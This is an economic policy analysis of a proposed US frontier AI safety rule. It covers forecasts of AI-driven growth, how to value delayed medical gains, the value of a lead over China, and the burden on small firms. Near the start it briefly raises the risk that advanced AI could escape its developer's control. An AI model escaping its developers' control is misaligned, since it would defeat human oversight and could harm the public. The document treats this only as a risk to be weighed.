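In such a scenario, a three-month delay would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at today's level of output if AI added 20 percentage points a year to growth and all of that increase depended on new models. That is more than 100 times the cost in the middle scenario.

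But AI that could cause explosive growth would be much more dangerous. It would have to do most of the work of scientists and engineers with little supervision, and the same abilities could help someone design a weapon or let the AI escape its developer's control. In Gan's model, for example, full-speed development comes with a high chance of losing control of AI. An agency that uses a forecast of explosive growth to estimate the cost of delay must therefore use the same forecast to estimate the harm the rule prevents.

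Using one forecast for costs and another for benefits can reverse the result. Suppose that with slow progress a rule costs $2 billion a year and prevents $3 billion of expected harm, and that with fast progress it costs $65 billion and prevents $90 billion. The rule is worth having in both cases. But an opponent who compared the fast-progress cost with the slow-progress benefit would find a net loss of $62 billion, and a supporter who compared the slow-progress cost with the fast-progress benefit would find a net gain of $88 billion.

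Fast growth could also come from companies making much better use of existing models. That growth would add little to the danger from new models, but the rule would also delay little of it because the frontier share would be low. The agency should also use the same frontier share to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. A critic of the rule can't consistently argue that new models will transform the economy but be no more dangerous than today's.

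### Choosing a range

CBO's forecast would be the easiest to defend because it comes from a nonpartisan official body, but it is probably too low by now. CBO based it on economic developments up to 3 December 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since then. Arnon's 25 per cent saving has a similar weakness, because it averages studies that mostly tested tools from 2022 to 2024. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes published estimates as "generally conservative" because they rely on historical data that largely do not separate AI from other information technology.

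The case for about 0.4 points a year as the middle figure is stronger, because several methods give similar results. Anthropic's corrected estimate is 0.36 to 0.48 points, but it assumes universal adoption. The midpoint of the OECD range is about 0.5. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario that a Yale team built from a survey of economists, technologists and others. In that scenario, productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year over five years, up from 1.8 per cent in the last decade. If productivity here means output per hour and AI causes the whole increase, the increase is equivalent to about 0.4 points of TFP growth. These methods share some data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

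The agency might also feel pressure to use the White House's growth forecast. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that the administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0 per cent a year, while CBO expects 1.8 per cent. The 1.2-point gap reflects disagreement about the whole economy, including the size of the workforce, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as AI's contribution.

The agency would also have to give each scenario a probability. With a 60 per cent chance of the slow scenario, 30 per cent of the middle and 10 per cent of the fast, the expected cost of a three-month delay is $11 billion a year, more than half of it from the fast scenario. Moving one percentage point from the slow scenario to explosive growth would raise the expected cost to about $25 billion. A single expected value would therefore depend mostly on the probabilities for which there is the least evidence.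 The agency should show the cost and the prevented harm for each scenario before showing how the total changes with different probabilities.

A court would probably accept a wide range of growth forecasts more readily than an inconsistent use of them. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on shareholder voting partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had framed its costs and benefits inconsistently. If an agency assumed fast AI progress when estimating an AI rule's costs and slow progress when estimating its benefits, or the reverse, the rule would be open to the same challenge.

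An agency could not tell from later GDP figures which forecast was right. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 falls between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. The middle estimate of the cost of a three-month delay is less than 0.04 per cent of output, far too small to detect within a range that wide. To check its forecast, the agency would have to track the separate steps between the rule and its effect on output, such as how late models come out and how soon companies start using them.

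## How would delayed health gains be valued?

Growth forecasts leave out most of what people gain from living longer and being ill less often. An agency would price those gains separately, at about $14 million for each death prevented. At that price, a three-month delay to a treatment that prevents 10,000 deaths a year would cost about $35 billion. But most possible treatments fail, scientists might find this one without a new frontier model, and patients would wait years for it anyway. Together, these factors reduce the expected loss to roughly $1 billion.

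### The price of a small risk

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $141 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and the total they would pay, $14.1 million, is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). The US Department of Transportation stresses that it is a value for reductions in risk, not for life itself. Researchers estimate it mainly from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs and from surveys.

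*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value of a statistical life (VSL) as $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department started from a research review that implied $9.0 million in 2013, then adjusted that figure for inflation and higher real incomes. It expects the VSL to keep rising with real earnings, to $15.6 million by 2035.

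The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives an almost identical figure, $14.2 million for 2025, so an AI agency's choice between the two departments' central figures makes little difference. The health department's range matters much more, because its top value is over three times its bottom value.

The VSL is the same for a patient of 30 and a patient of 85. Some analysts prefer the *value of a statistical life year*, which makes the estimated benefit depend on how much longer people live. To calculate it, the health department divides the VSL of $14.1 million by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, 40.7 years, after discounting the later years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the 40.7 years count as 23.1, so each is worth about $611,000. At 7 per cent they count as 13.7, and each is worth $1.03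 million. The higher rate raises the value of each year because the same VSL is divided by fewer discounted years, although a higher discount rate normally reduces the value of future benefits.

The choice of method could greatly change the estimated value of health gains from AI, because cancer and heart disease mostly kill older people. A treatment that gives a patient five more years is worth about $2.8 million by the life-year method at a 3 per cent discount rate, or $4.2 million at 7 per cent, compared with $14.1 million by the VSL. The 2003 Circular A-4 suggests that agencies consider showing estimates from both methods. Under the circular, agencies should not adjust the VSL for age, and should use a higher value per life-year for older people.

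### Illness and the fight over QALYs

Many treatments make people healthier without preventing many deaths. Analysts value these gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated by multiplying the years a person spends in a state of health by a quality-of-life score, where 1 is full health. If a drug raises the score of 100,000 people from 0.8 to 0.9, they gain a total of 10,000 QALYs a year.

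Kearsley values a QALY at $726,000 with a 3 per cent discount rate and $1,205,000 with 7 per cent. A three-month delay to that drug would therefore cost $1.8 billion at the lower rate or $3.0 billion at the higher. Under Circular A-4, agencies should preferably use direct evidence of what people would pay to avoid an illness, but may use quality-of-life scores when they lack it.

Disability groups object that QALYs make some lives count for less. If a disabled woman's quality of life scores 0.6, a drug that extends her life by a year counts as 0.6 of a QALY, while the same year for someone in full health counts as 1. The US Code bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives. Partnership to Improve Patient Care's *PIPC Stakeholder Comment on GLOBE* (2026) argues that a Medicare payment model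 called GLOBE appears to violate this ban.

Defenders of QALYs think the critics misdescribe how analysts use them. Researchers in Boston argued that QALY studies may show more benefit for people with severe conditions, because these people can have the most health to gain (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024).

The ban does not mention regulatory analysis, and the health department still publishes a value per QALY for its own rules. Politicians have tried to extend the ban to other health programmes, not to regulatory analysis. According to Partnership to Improve Patient Care, the House passed a bill in February 2024 that would have extended it to private Medicare plans. A June 2025 bill would add Medicaid and federal employees' insurance, according to congress.wiki's summary.

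An AI agency could avoid much of the dispute by following the health department's practice. The department uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) when a rule changes how ill people are, but ordinary life years when it changes how long they live, so an extra year of life counts in full for a disabled person.

### Three months late

For deaths, the calculation is:

expected cost = deaths averted a year × chance of success × frontier share × delay in years × VSL ÷ (1 + r)^t

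The frontier share is again the part of the gain that needs new models, r is the discount rate, and t is the number of years until patients would have had the treatment.

Suppose a drug would prevent 10,000 American deaths a year, about a quarter of the number caused by breast cancer. A three-month delay would result in 2,500 more deaths. Suppose also that the drug would have reached patients in 2035, nine years from now, when the VSL will be $15.6 million. Its chance of success is set at 10 per cent, close to the usual rate for drugs that enter human trials, and the frontier share at 40 per cent, as in the middle growth scenario.

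| What the estimate includes | Expected deaths | Value in 2035 | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 2,500 | $39bn | $29.9bn | $21.2bn |
| Delay and chance of success | 250 | $3.9bn | $3.0bn | $2.1bn |
| Delay, chance of success and frontier share | 100 | $1.6bn | $1.2bn | $0.85bn |

The value in the last row is about $0.4 billion with the health department's low VSL and about $1.8 billion with its high VSL. If each patient would have gained five years of life, the life-year method gives about $0.25 billion at either rate.

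Spread over ten years, the last row comes to $120 million to $140 million a year, well within the range for compliance spending. The first row comes to $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion a year. A critic who quotes the first row assumes that the drug is certain to work and that nobody could find it without the delayed model.

The loss happens once per drug. After its late start, the drug prevents 10,000 deaths a year, so the agency should not count 2,500 deaths against the rule every year. But a rule that delays every model released over a decade would also delay every treatment that depends on one of them. Delaying twenty candidates like this one would cost $17 billion to $24 billion.

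### What AI has done for patients so far

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the most advanced drug often described as AI-designed. The biotech company Nimbus found it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, and sold it to Takeda. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports two late-stage trials with 1,801 patients in total. After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30 per cent on an older pill, apremilast, and 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival drug of the same type, in a direct comparison.

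These are good results, but an agency could not credit them to frontier models. Zasocitinib was in human trials before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To value a delay to such a drug, the agency would also have to compare the drug with the pills patients can already take, not with the placebo. Since psoriasis rarely kills, nearly all of the gain would be in QALYs.

Insilico Medicine used its own AI software to find and design rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease that is usually fatal. In a 12-week trial of 71 people, average lung capacity improved in patients on the highest dose and fell slightly in those on the placebo. The trial was too small and too short to tell whether the drug helps people live longer.

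The evidence is stronger for diagnosis. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists using it found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Earlier detection should save some lives, but some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, so an analyst can't assume that deaths would also fall by 29 per cent. Hospitals can also adopt software like this much faster than a company can develop a drug, so discounting would reduce the estimated loss from a delay by less.

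None of these tools would have had to wait under the reference rule. The mammogram software is a specialised image reader, far smaller than a frontier model. Training AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, took a tiny fraction of the 10^26 operations at which the FRONTIER Act starts to apply. If most medical progress comes from specialised models, the frontier share for health could be well under 40 per cent. It would be higher if scientists come to rely on general models to plan experiments and run the specialised tools.

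### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic offered an example of that in September 2026, when it said that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Beside the gene for one of these enzymes, an agent found a repeating DNA pattern similar to one in CRISPR, the system behind today's gene-editing tools. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports Anthropic's claim that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

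Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic had not published them in a peer-reviewed journal.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the system, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his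 work.

The harm from a delay depends more on when other scientists would have learned of the system without Claude than on who deserves the credit. If Mestre's group was about to publish, delaying Claude by three months would have set science back very little. Even if his group had never existed, another scientist might have done the same search by hand, and AI would then have saved at most the weeks or months that Anthropic mentions. For every claimed AI discovery, an agency should ask when scientists would have learned of it without AI.

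The enzyme work also took place in Anthropic's own laboratory, where the reference rule would not have delayed use of the model. A developer could perhaps also share an unreleased model with selected hospitals and universities, if the rule did not treat that as a release.

Mestre used Claude to write code, draft papers and do administrative work, and said it had completely changed how he did science. If thousands of researchers each save a few hours a week, the total gain could matter more than any single discovery, though much of it comes from models already on sale.

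### Does a late model mean a late drug?

*Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) repeats the figure that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop. Human trials and official approval usually account for more than half of that. The two trials of zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, ran for 52 and 60 weeks, and even with an AI model, doctors have to wait a year to find out how a patient is doing after a year. The FDA had begun its review by September 2026 and should decide in mid-March, according to *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026).

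Long trials limit how much AI can speed up medicine, but they don't by themselves offset a delay in discovering a drug. If scientists find a drug three months late and the trials take as long as usual, patients get it three months late.

The delay shrinks if the drug would have had to wait for something else anyway. Suppose a company has ten promising drugs and enough money and patients to test two at a time. A drug that would have waited a year for its trial can be discovered three months late without delaying the trial. Better models could make such queues more common, because they would produce more candidates without increasing the number of patients available for trials.

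AI can shorten some of the work around a trial. Anthropic said that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for writing up clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Anthropic sells Claude, and other work may have gone on during those ten weeks. If the claim holds, the time saved would offset most of a three-month delay for drugs that were waiting only for this paperwork. But Novo Nordisk used a model available in 2025, so the saving belongs in the baseline.

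A safety rule could delay the use of AI in biology more than other uses. Knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine can also help someone design a weapon, so testers would examine these abilities most closely. A developer might withhold them even after releasing the rest of the model. An agency that assumed the same three-month delay for every use could therefore underestimate the loss to medicine. Giving approved laboratories early access would reduce that loss.

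### The case that delay costs lives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the United Nations in September that AI could bring "profound progress in the near future on diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". If he is right, an example based on one drug leaves out most of the loss from delay, because better models would speed up work on many diseases at once.

About 3 million Americans die each year. If medicine developed with AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a three-month delay would lead to 75,000 additional deaths, a loss of $1.1 trillion at today's value of a statistical life. With a 10 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent frontier share, the expected loss is 3,000 lives, or $42 billion before discounting. These deaths could not be reversed even if the technology later caught up. They would also be hard to see, because nobody could say which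 patients a drug would have saved if it had arrived in March rather than June. Critics of the FDA have long made this argument about slow drug approvals.

The reply is that a death in a catastrophe should be valued at the same amount. If the rule lowered the chance of a disaster that kills a million Americans by 0.3 percentage points, it would save an expected 3,000 lives, as many as would be lost to the delay. It is hard to know whether a rule could do that, or whether AI will prevent a tenth of all deaths. An analyst who values the cancer patients' lives at $14.1 million each therefore can't leave out the victims of an engineered pandemic just because their deaths are uncertain.

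Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has found that the prospect of longer lives can justify accepting more risk from AI than higher incomes can. Extra income matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life keep much of their value. Possible medical advances are therefore probably the best economic argument for developing AI quickly. They are also a reason for caution, because a large enough catastrophe would prevent later cures.

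### Identified, probable and speculative lives

An *identified life* is that of a particular person, such as a named patient who will die without an existing drug. People often pay far more than the VSL suggests to rescue someone they can name. A rule about future models would rarely involve such a person.

*Probable lives* are those of people nobody can name but whose number analysts can estimate from data. If a rule postpones the launch of a heart drug that has passed its trials, analysts can use the trial results and the number of patients to make a reasonable estimate of how many extra deaths the delay will cause. Agencies developed the value of a statistical life (VSL) for cases like this.

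*Speculative lives* depend on discoveries that nobody has made. They include nearly all the lives that might be lost through delay under a frontier AI rule, and many of the lives the rule might save by preventing a catastrophe.

An agency could give delayed health gains no dollar value. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the values were too uncertain (The Regulatory Review, *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*, 2026). Decades of studies link fine particles to early deaths, which is much better evidence than anyone has for cures that future AI models might find. An agency that applied the same standard to an AI rule would leave both the cures and the catastrophes out of its total. But leaving them out has the same effect on the total as valuing the lives at zero,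 and readers may not notice.

The analysis would be more informative if it put probable lives in the main estimate and speculative ones in a separate table, with the assumptions beside each figure. The undiscovered drug in the worked example would then add nothing to the main estimate, and the separate table would show $0.85 billion to $1.2 billion beside the assumptions of 10 per cent and 40 per cent. If a frontier model helped find such a drug, the agency could move it into the main estimate once trial results were available, and replace the 10 per cent with the success rate for drugs at that stage.

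## Can ground lost to China be given a dollar value?

Agencies have an accepted dollar value for a small risk of death but none for a month of technological lead over China. They could estimate the profits that American companies would lose to Chinese ones, but the rest, including any military disadvantage, would mostly have to stay unpriced. An agency could still calculate how much a month of lead would have to be worth for the reference rule's costs to exceed its benefits. If the rule delays releases by a month and prevents $8 billion of expected harm a year, that break-even value is about $3.6 billion a year.

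### What the country would lose

Suppose a Brazilian bank pays an American developer $1 million a year for a model that costs $400,000 a year to run. If the developer's next model is late and the bank switches to another American company with the same costs, the $600,000 a year in profit is transferred from one American firm to another, and the United States as a whole loses nothing. If the bank switches to a Chinese company, the United States loses that profit.

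Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, report effects abroad separately, and count transfers from the United States to other nations as costs. So the agency would count the $600,000 as a cost (less any share that would have gone to foreign shareholders) without subtracting the Chinese company's gain. The 2023 draft expanded the guidance on geographic scope (Hay and Xie 2023). An analyst who weighted everyone in the world equally would treat most of the lost sale as a transfer.

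The estimates of productivity lost to delay leave out profits from foreign customers, which an agency could add. If American developers sell $50 billion of AI services abroad each year, keep 60 per cent of that after running costs, and lose 1 per cent of the sales to Chinese rivals because of a month's delay, the loss is $300 million a year. If they lose 10 per cent, it is $3 billion. These figures are all assumptions, but an agency could better estimate the share of sales lost by looking at what foreign customers did when earlier American releases were delayed.

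Lost wages are a much smaller cost than they look. An engineer who loses a $600,000 job and finds another at $550,000 loses $50,000 a year, plus what she would have earned between jobs.

Other American industries could lose too. A chip designer learns from the developers who push its products hardest, and those lessons may later make ordinary computers cheaper. Losing that knowledge is a cost, but losing the developers' orders mostly isn't, because the designer's staff and suppliers can work for somebody else. The growth forecasts already include what other companies gain from using AI, so an agency would need evidence of a separate effect before adding anything for spillovers.

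Losing influence over technical standards can lead to costs, though the loss is not itself a cost or a transfer. For example, if other countries adopted a Chinese method of identifying AI agents online, American companies might have to spend, say, $200 million redesigning their products. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. Under the draft, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would form coalitions with like-minded governments, excluding China, to promote American standards. Standards committees usually take years, so releasing a model a month late seems unlikely to change who writes the standards. A federal rule might even increase American influence if other countries copied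 its tests.

A military or intelligence disadvantage would be a real cost, possibly the largest. If a Chinese model found flaws in the software of American power stations before American defenders did, US residents would suffer the damage. But national security has no market price, and wage data and surveys don't help much in valuing it.

### From a rule to a smaller lead

A safety rule reduces the United States' lead over China only if it slows American developers more than Chinese developers. The lost ground is a cost to Americans only if the smaller lead harms them.

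Compliance spending alone would slow American developers very little. In the high case, a company that had just entered the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend 2.3 per cent of its AI budget on compliance. If its research slowed in proportion, a year's progress would take about eight days longer. The delay would add up to nearly three months over a decade only if the company's budget never grew. For a developer spending $30 billion a year, the delay would be less than a day each year.

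Delay matters more, although a developer can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. American agencies could use it too, if the rule did not count that as a release. Delay would then shrink the gap between the American and Chinese models on sale, while American laboratories stayed about as far ahead as before.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to file their algorithms with regulators, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, officials dropped blanket licensing and an unrealistic requirement for accurate output from the draft measures, and scholars suggest that competition with the United States shaped such choices. The Chinese measures are strictest about content, so they probably delay developers less than tests for dangerous capabilities would. Chinese developers must follow them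 whether or not the United States adopts a rule.

An American delay could also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American ones. They can train their models on the answers of an American model once it is on sale, and they can copy published methods. Researchers also move between companies and countries, and Abiri reports that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. A Chinese company that only copied would be delayed by a month for every month an American release slipped, so the gap would stay the same, while one that relied entirely on its own research wouldn't be delayed at all. Most companies presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

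How much a month's delay matters depends partly on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from about four to fourteen months. If every American release came out a month late and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink to six months and stay there.

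Test scores can make America's lead over China look much smaller. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a public ranking of chatbots fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. But MMLU had become too easy for the leading models by then, so similar scores could hide large differences in ability. The figures are also nearly two years old.

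None of these measures covers everything an agency would care about. Epoch AI's index averages many benchmarks, so the gap in cyberattack capability, which matters more for security, could be much larger or smaller than the average. Comparisons of open and closed models are a poor substitute for comparing the two countries, because American companies publish model weights too. A lead in models is also different from a lead in computing power, and Abiri estimates that America has roughly ten times China's computing capacity.

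Harm is the hardest part to establish. An army that takes two years to put a new model into service gains little from getting it a month earlier. But a month could matter a lot if one country were close to building AI that could do most AI research by itself, since the first to get there might then widen its lead. Losing a month might do almost no harm to a country that is seven months ahead, but a lot to one that is only a month ahead. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that every month has the same value.

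### Could a rule protect the lead?

The Trump administration's official position is that regulation puts the United States at risk of losing the AI race. In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". But he was objecting to state laws, and he asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her draft would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both argued for one light federal rule instead of many state laws.

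A stricter version of the argument is that any burden at all erodes the lead. This is hard to deny, since an engineer writing a safety report isn't improving a model. But a loss of at most eight days a year is small compared with a lead of several months, so the argument is a strong objection mainly to rules that delay releases.

Security rules could protect the lead by preventing theft. Suppose the theft of a leading model's weights would wipe out a seven-month lead for a year. A rule that cut the yearly chance of such a theft by 14 percentage points, a very large reduction, would save one month of lead on average, enough to cancel a one-month delay to every release. If the rule delayed releases by only three days, a cut of 1.4 points would be enough. A rule that only made developers describe their security practices might not achieve even a 1.4-point cut against a determined government.

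Abiri argues that a country that deregulates to win the AI race makes both sides less safe. He says the case for deregulation assumes that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty releases take away. He makes a good case against the first assumption, because knowledge spreads quickly through published models, leaks and people changing jobs. But short leads also weaken his argument, because although a month gained by cutting safety rules would soon disappear, a month lost to those rules would be a larger share of the remaining lead.

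In arguing that leads don't last, he cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had held back innovation, and found higher research spending at the affected firms. An agency couldn't use that study to show that safety rules barely slow developers, because export controls take away customers or suppliers, while a testing rule takes up researchers' time.

An American analysis can still include dangers to both sides. If a Chinese developer cuts its safety tests to keep up, and criminals then use its model to attack American hospitals, the agency should count the damage to US residents. If an American rule instead persuades Chinese developers to test more, the agency should count the reduced harm to US residents as a benefit. There seems to be no good evidence about which response is more likely.

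### How Commerce handled the question for chips

The Commerce Department faced a similar problem in January 2025, when it published the AI diffusion rule. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for destinations that raised no security concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives national security and foreign policy as the grounds for the rule.

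The bureau discussed technological leadership but does not appear to have published a dollar estimate of the rule's effect on the American lead. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it quoted Congress's statement in the 2018 export-control law that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. It then gave leadership as a reason for giving companies four months to comply. The Federal Register entry marks the rule as significant but lists no supporting documents in the docket, though an analysis may exist elsewhere.

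Outside experts disagreed on whether the rule would help or hurt. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned that it could strengthen China by making other countries choose between China and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said the rule closed gaps that let thieves steal model weights, but also discussed the damage to allies. A dollar estimate would have to weigh any lead lost in foreign markets against any lead preserved by preventing theft, and nobody seems to have attempted one.

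The Trump administration did as little calculation when it dropped the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. The law firm Pillsbury quotes Commerce's claim of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". Yet the government's regulatory agenda listed the planned repeal as "Other Significant", the category for important rules that an agency does not expect to reach the $100 million threshold for a full analysis.

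The bureau sent a new rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO found in May that the old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations but was not being enforced.

Some chip controls do not involve a published rule. Commerce restricted Nvidia's sales to China by writing to the company, and Abiri notes that the restrictions cost Nvidia about $8 billion of sales in a single quarter of 2025. The $8 billion is revenue, so it overstates the cost to the country, but it shows how large a decision an agency can make without publishing an analysis.

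An agency writing a frontier AI rule probably couldn't do the same. Congress exempted rules under the 2018 export-control law from the usual public-comment requirements and from most court review, so Commerce faced little risk that a judge would find its analysis too thin. Rules under the FRONTIER Act would go through notice and comment, and companies could challenge them in court.

Homeland security rules offer a better precedent. In 2016, the Coast Guard issued a rule on electronic readers for port workers' identity cards. It could not predict how many terrorist attacks the readers would stop, so it calculated how often the rule would have to prevent one for the avoided damage to cover the rule's cost. A rule that cost $20 million a year, for example, would have to prevent one $5 billion attack every 250 years. Officials could then judge whether that was plausible.

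### What would a month have to be worth?

An agency can use the same method, known as break-even analysis, for the lead over China. The unknown here is the yearly value of being one month further ahead:

threshold value = (harm prevented − compliance cost − cost of delay) ÷ months of lead lost

The table applies this to the reference rule with a one-month delay. It uses the high estimate of compliance costs ($0.6 billion a year) and the middle estimate of the cost of delay ($3.8 billion a year), so the rule costs $4.4 billion a year, excluding the value of any lost lead over China. The amounts of harm prevented are assumptions. The last column covers the case in which Chinese developers slow down half as much as American ones.

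| Expected harm prevented | Left after compliance and delay | Threshold if the lead shrinks by a month | Threshold if it shrinks by half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn a year | $0.6bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn |
| $8bn a year | $3.6bn | $3.6bn | $7.2bn |
| $20bn a year | $15.6bn | $15.6bn | $31bn |

In the middle row, the rule is worth having unless a month of lead is worth more than $3.6 billion a year. Lost foreign profits would make up part of that. If they come to $0.3 billion, as in the first estimate above, security, spillovers and standards would have to account for the other $3.3 billion. If they come to $3 billion, those three would have to account for only $0.6 billion. The difference is large enough that it would be worth collecting data on foreign sales before arguing about national security.

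A longer delay lowers the threshold in two ways, because it shrinks the rule's surplus and gives up more of the lead. With a three-month delay and $20 billion of harm prevented, the surplus after compliance and delay costs is $7.9 billion. Dividing that by the three months of lead lost gives a threshold of $2.6 billion a month. With the same delay, a rule that prevented only $8 billion of harm would fail even if the lead were worth nothing. If tests cause no delay, the rule gives up so little of the lead that the argument about China hardly matters.

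Officials can use the threshold to ask whether the country should be willing to pay $3.6 billion a year to stay one month further ahead of China. This is a narrower question than what the lead is worth, which the threshold doesn't show. The sum is about 0.4 per cent of the roughly $900 billion that Congress authorised for national defence in 2026. A Pentagon official who has seen intelligence on Chinese models may have a firm view on whether to pay it, even if she could never name an exact value for the lead. If she says the answer depends on the size of the lead, the agency could show one threshold for a seven-month lead and ask her about a two-month lead separately.

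The agency could also estimate what it would cost to regain the lost month another way. If spending another $1 billion a year on catching chip smugglers would slow Chinese developers by a month, replacing the month lost to the rule would cost about $1 billion a year. In the middle row of the table, the rule would still have a net benefit of $2.6 billion a year after the government paid for that enforcement. This approach works only if Congress would provide the money and the government would not have spent it on catching smugglers anyway.

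## Would the rule keep small and new firms out?

The reference rule would probably keep out few frontier developers, because training a frontier model costs far more than complying would. But the burden would be greatest for the smallest developers. In the high case, compliance would cost 38 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer with $50 million in revenue, and 1.5 per cent for one with $5 billion. Agencies have to study how a rule affects small organisations, but they can leave start-ups that use frontier models without training any out of that study.

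### The Regulatory Flexibility Act

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 applies to rules that go through notice and comment, so it would apply to rules under the FRONTIER Act. It protects small businesses, small non-profits and local governments with fewer than 50,000 people. If a proposed rule would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of these entities, the agency must publish an *initial analysis* with the proposal. In it, the agency explains why it is acting, estimates how many small entities the rule will apply to, describes what they will have to do, and discusses cheaper alternatives such as longer deadlines or simpler reports.

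The *final analysis* comes with the final rule. In it, the agency answers the comments it received, describes how it reduced the burden on small entities and explains why it rejected other options. The agency does not have to choose the cheapest option.

An agency can skip both analyses if its head certifies that the rule will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities. The certification needs a factual basis, but the Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial".

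Since 1996, small entities have been able to challenge a certification or a final analysis in court, usually within a year of the final rule. A judge can send the rule back to the agency or block its enforcement against small entities. Judges mostly ask whether the agency made a reasonable effort. *Regulatory Flexibility Act Shepardizing* (2000), a digest of rulings, describes two from 1997. In one, the court accepted the Labor Department's view that a decision about construction "helpers" would affect few small entities. In the other, the court refused to hear an objection because nobody had properly raised it with the Environmental Protection Agency during the rulemaking. A start-up that thinks an AI rule will hurt it should therefore object during the comment period.

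### Is a rich start-up a small business?

The Commerce Department certified that its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. According to the Federal Register notice, a small business has at most $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. Commerce reasoned that exceeding the computing thresholds takes "vast computing power", which small entities don't usually have. It concluded that the companies affected, at most 15, were all "well-resourced technology companies".

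But the limits are based on revenue and staff, not how much money a firm has. A start-up with $2 billion from investors, 80 employees and no sales would count as a small business, but it could easily pay for a training run above the threshold.

Commerce's conclusion was probably still right, because the hours it estimated for the reports would have cost each of 15 companies only about $96,000 a year, even at a specialist's wage. The reference rule would cost a smaller developer $3 million to $19 million a year, so an agency could not certify it as easily if any of the 15 developers were small.

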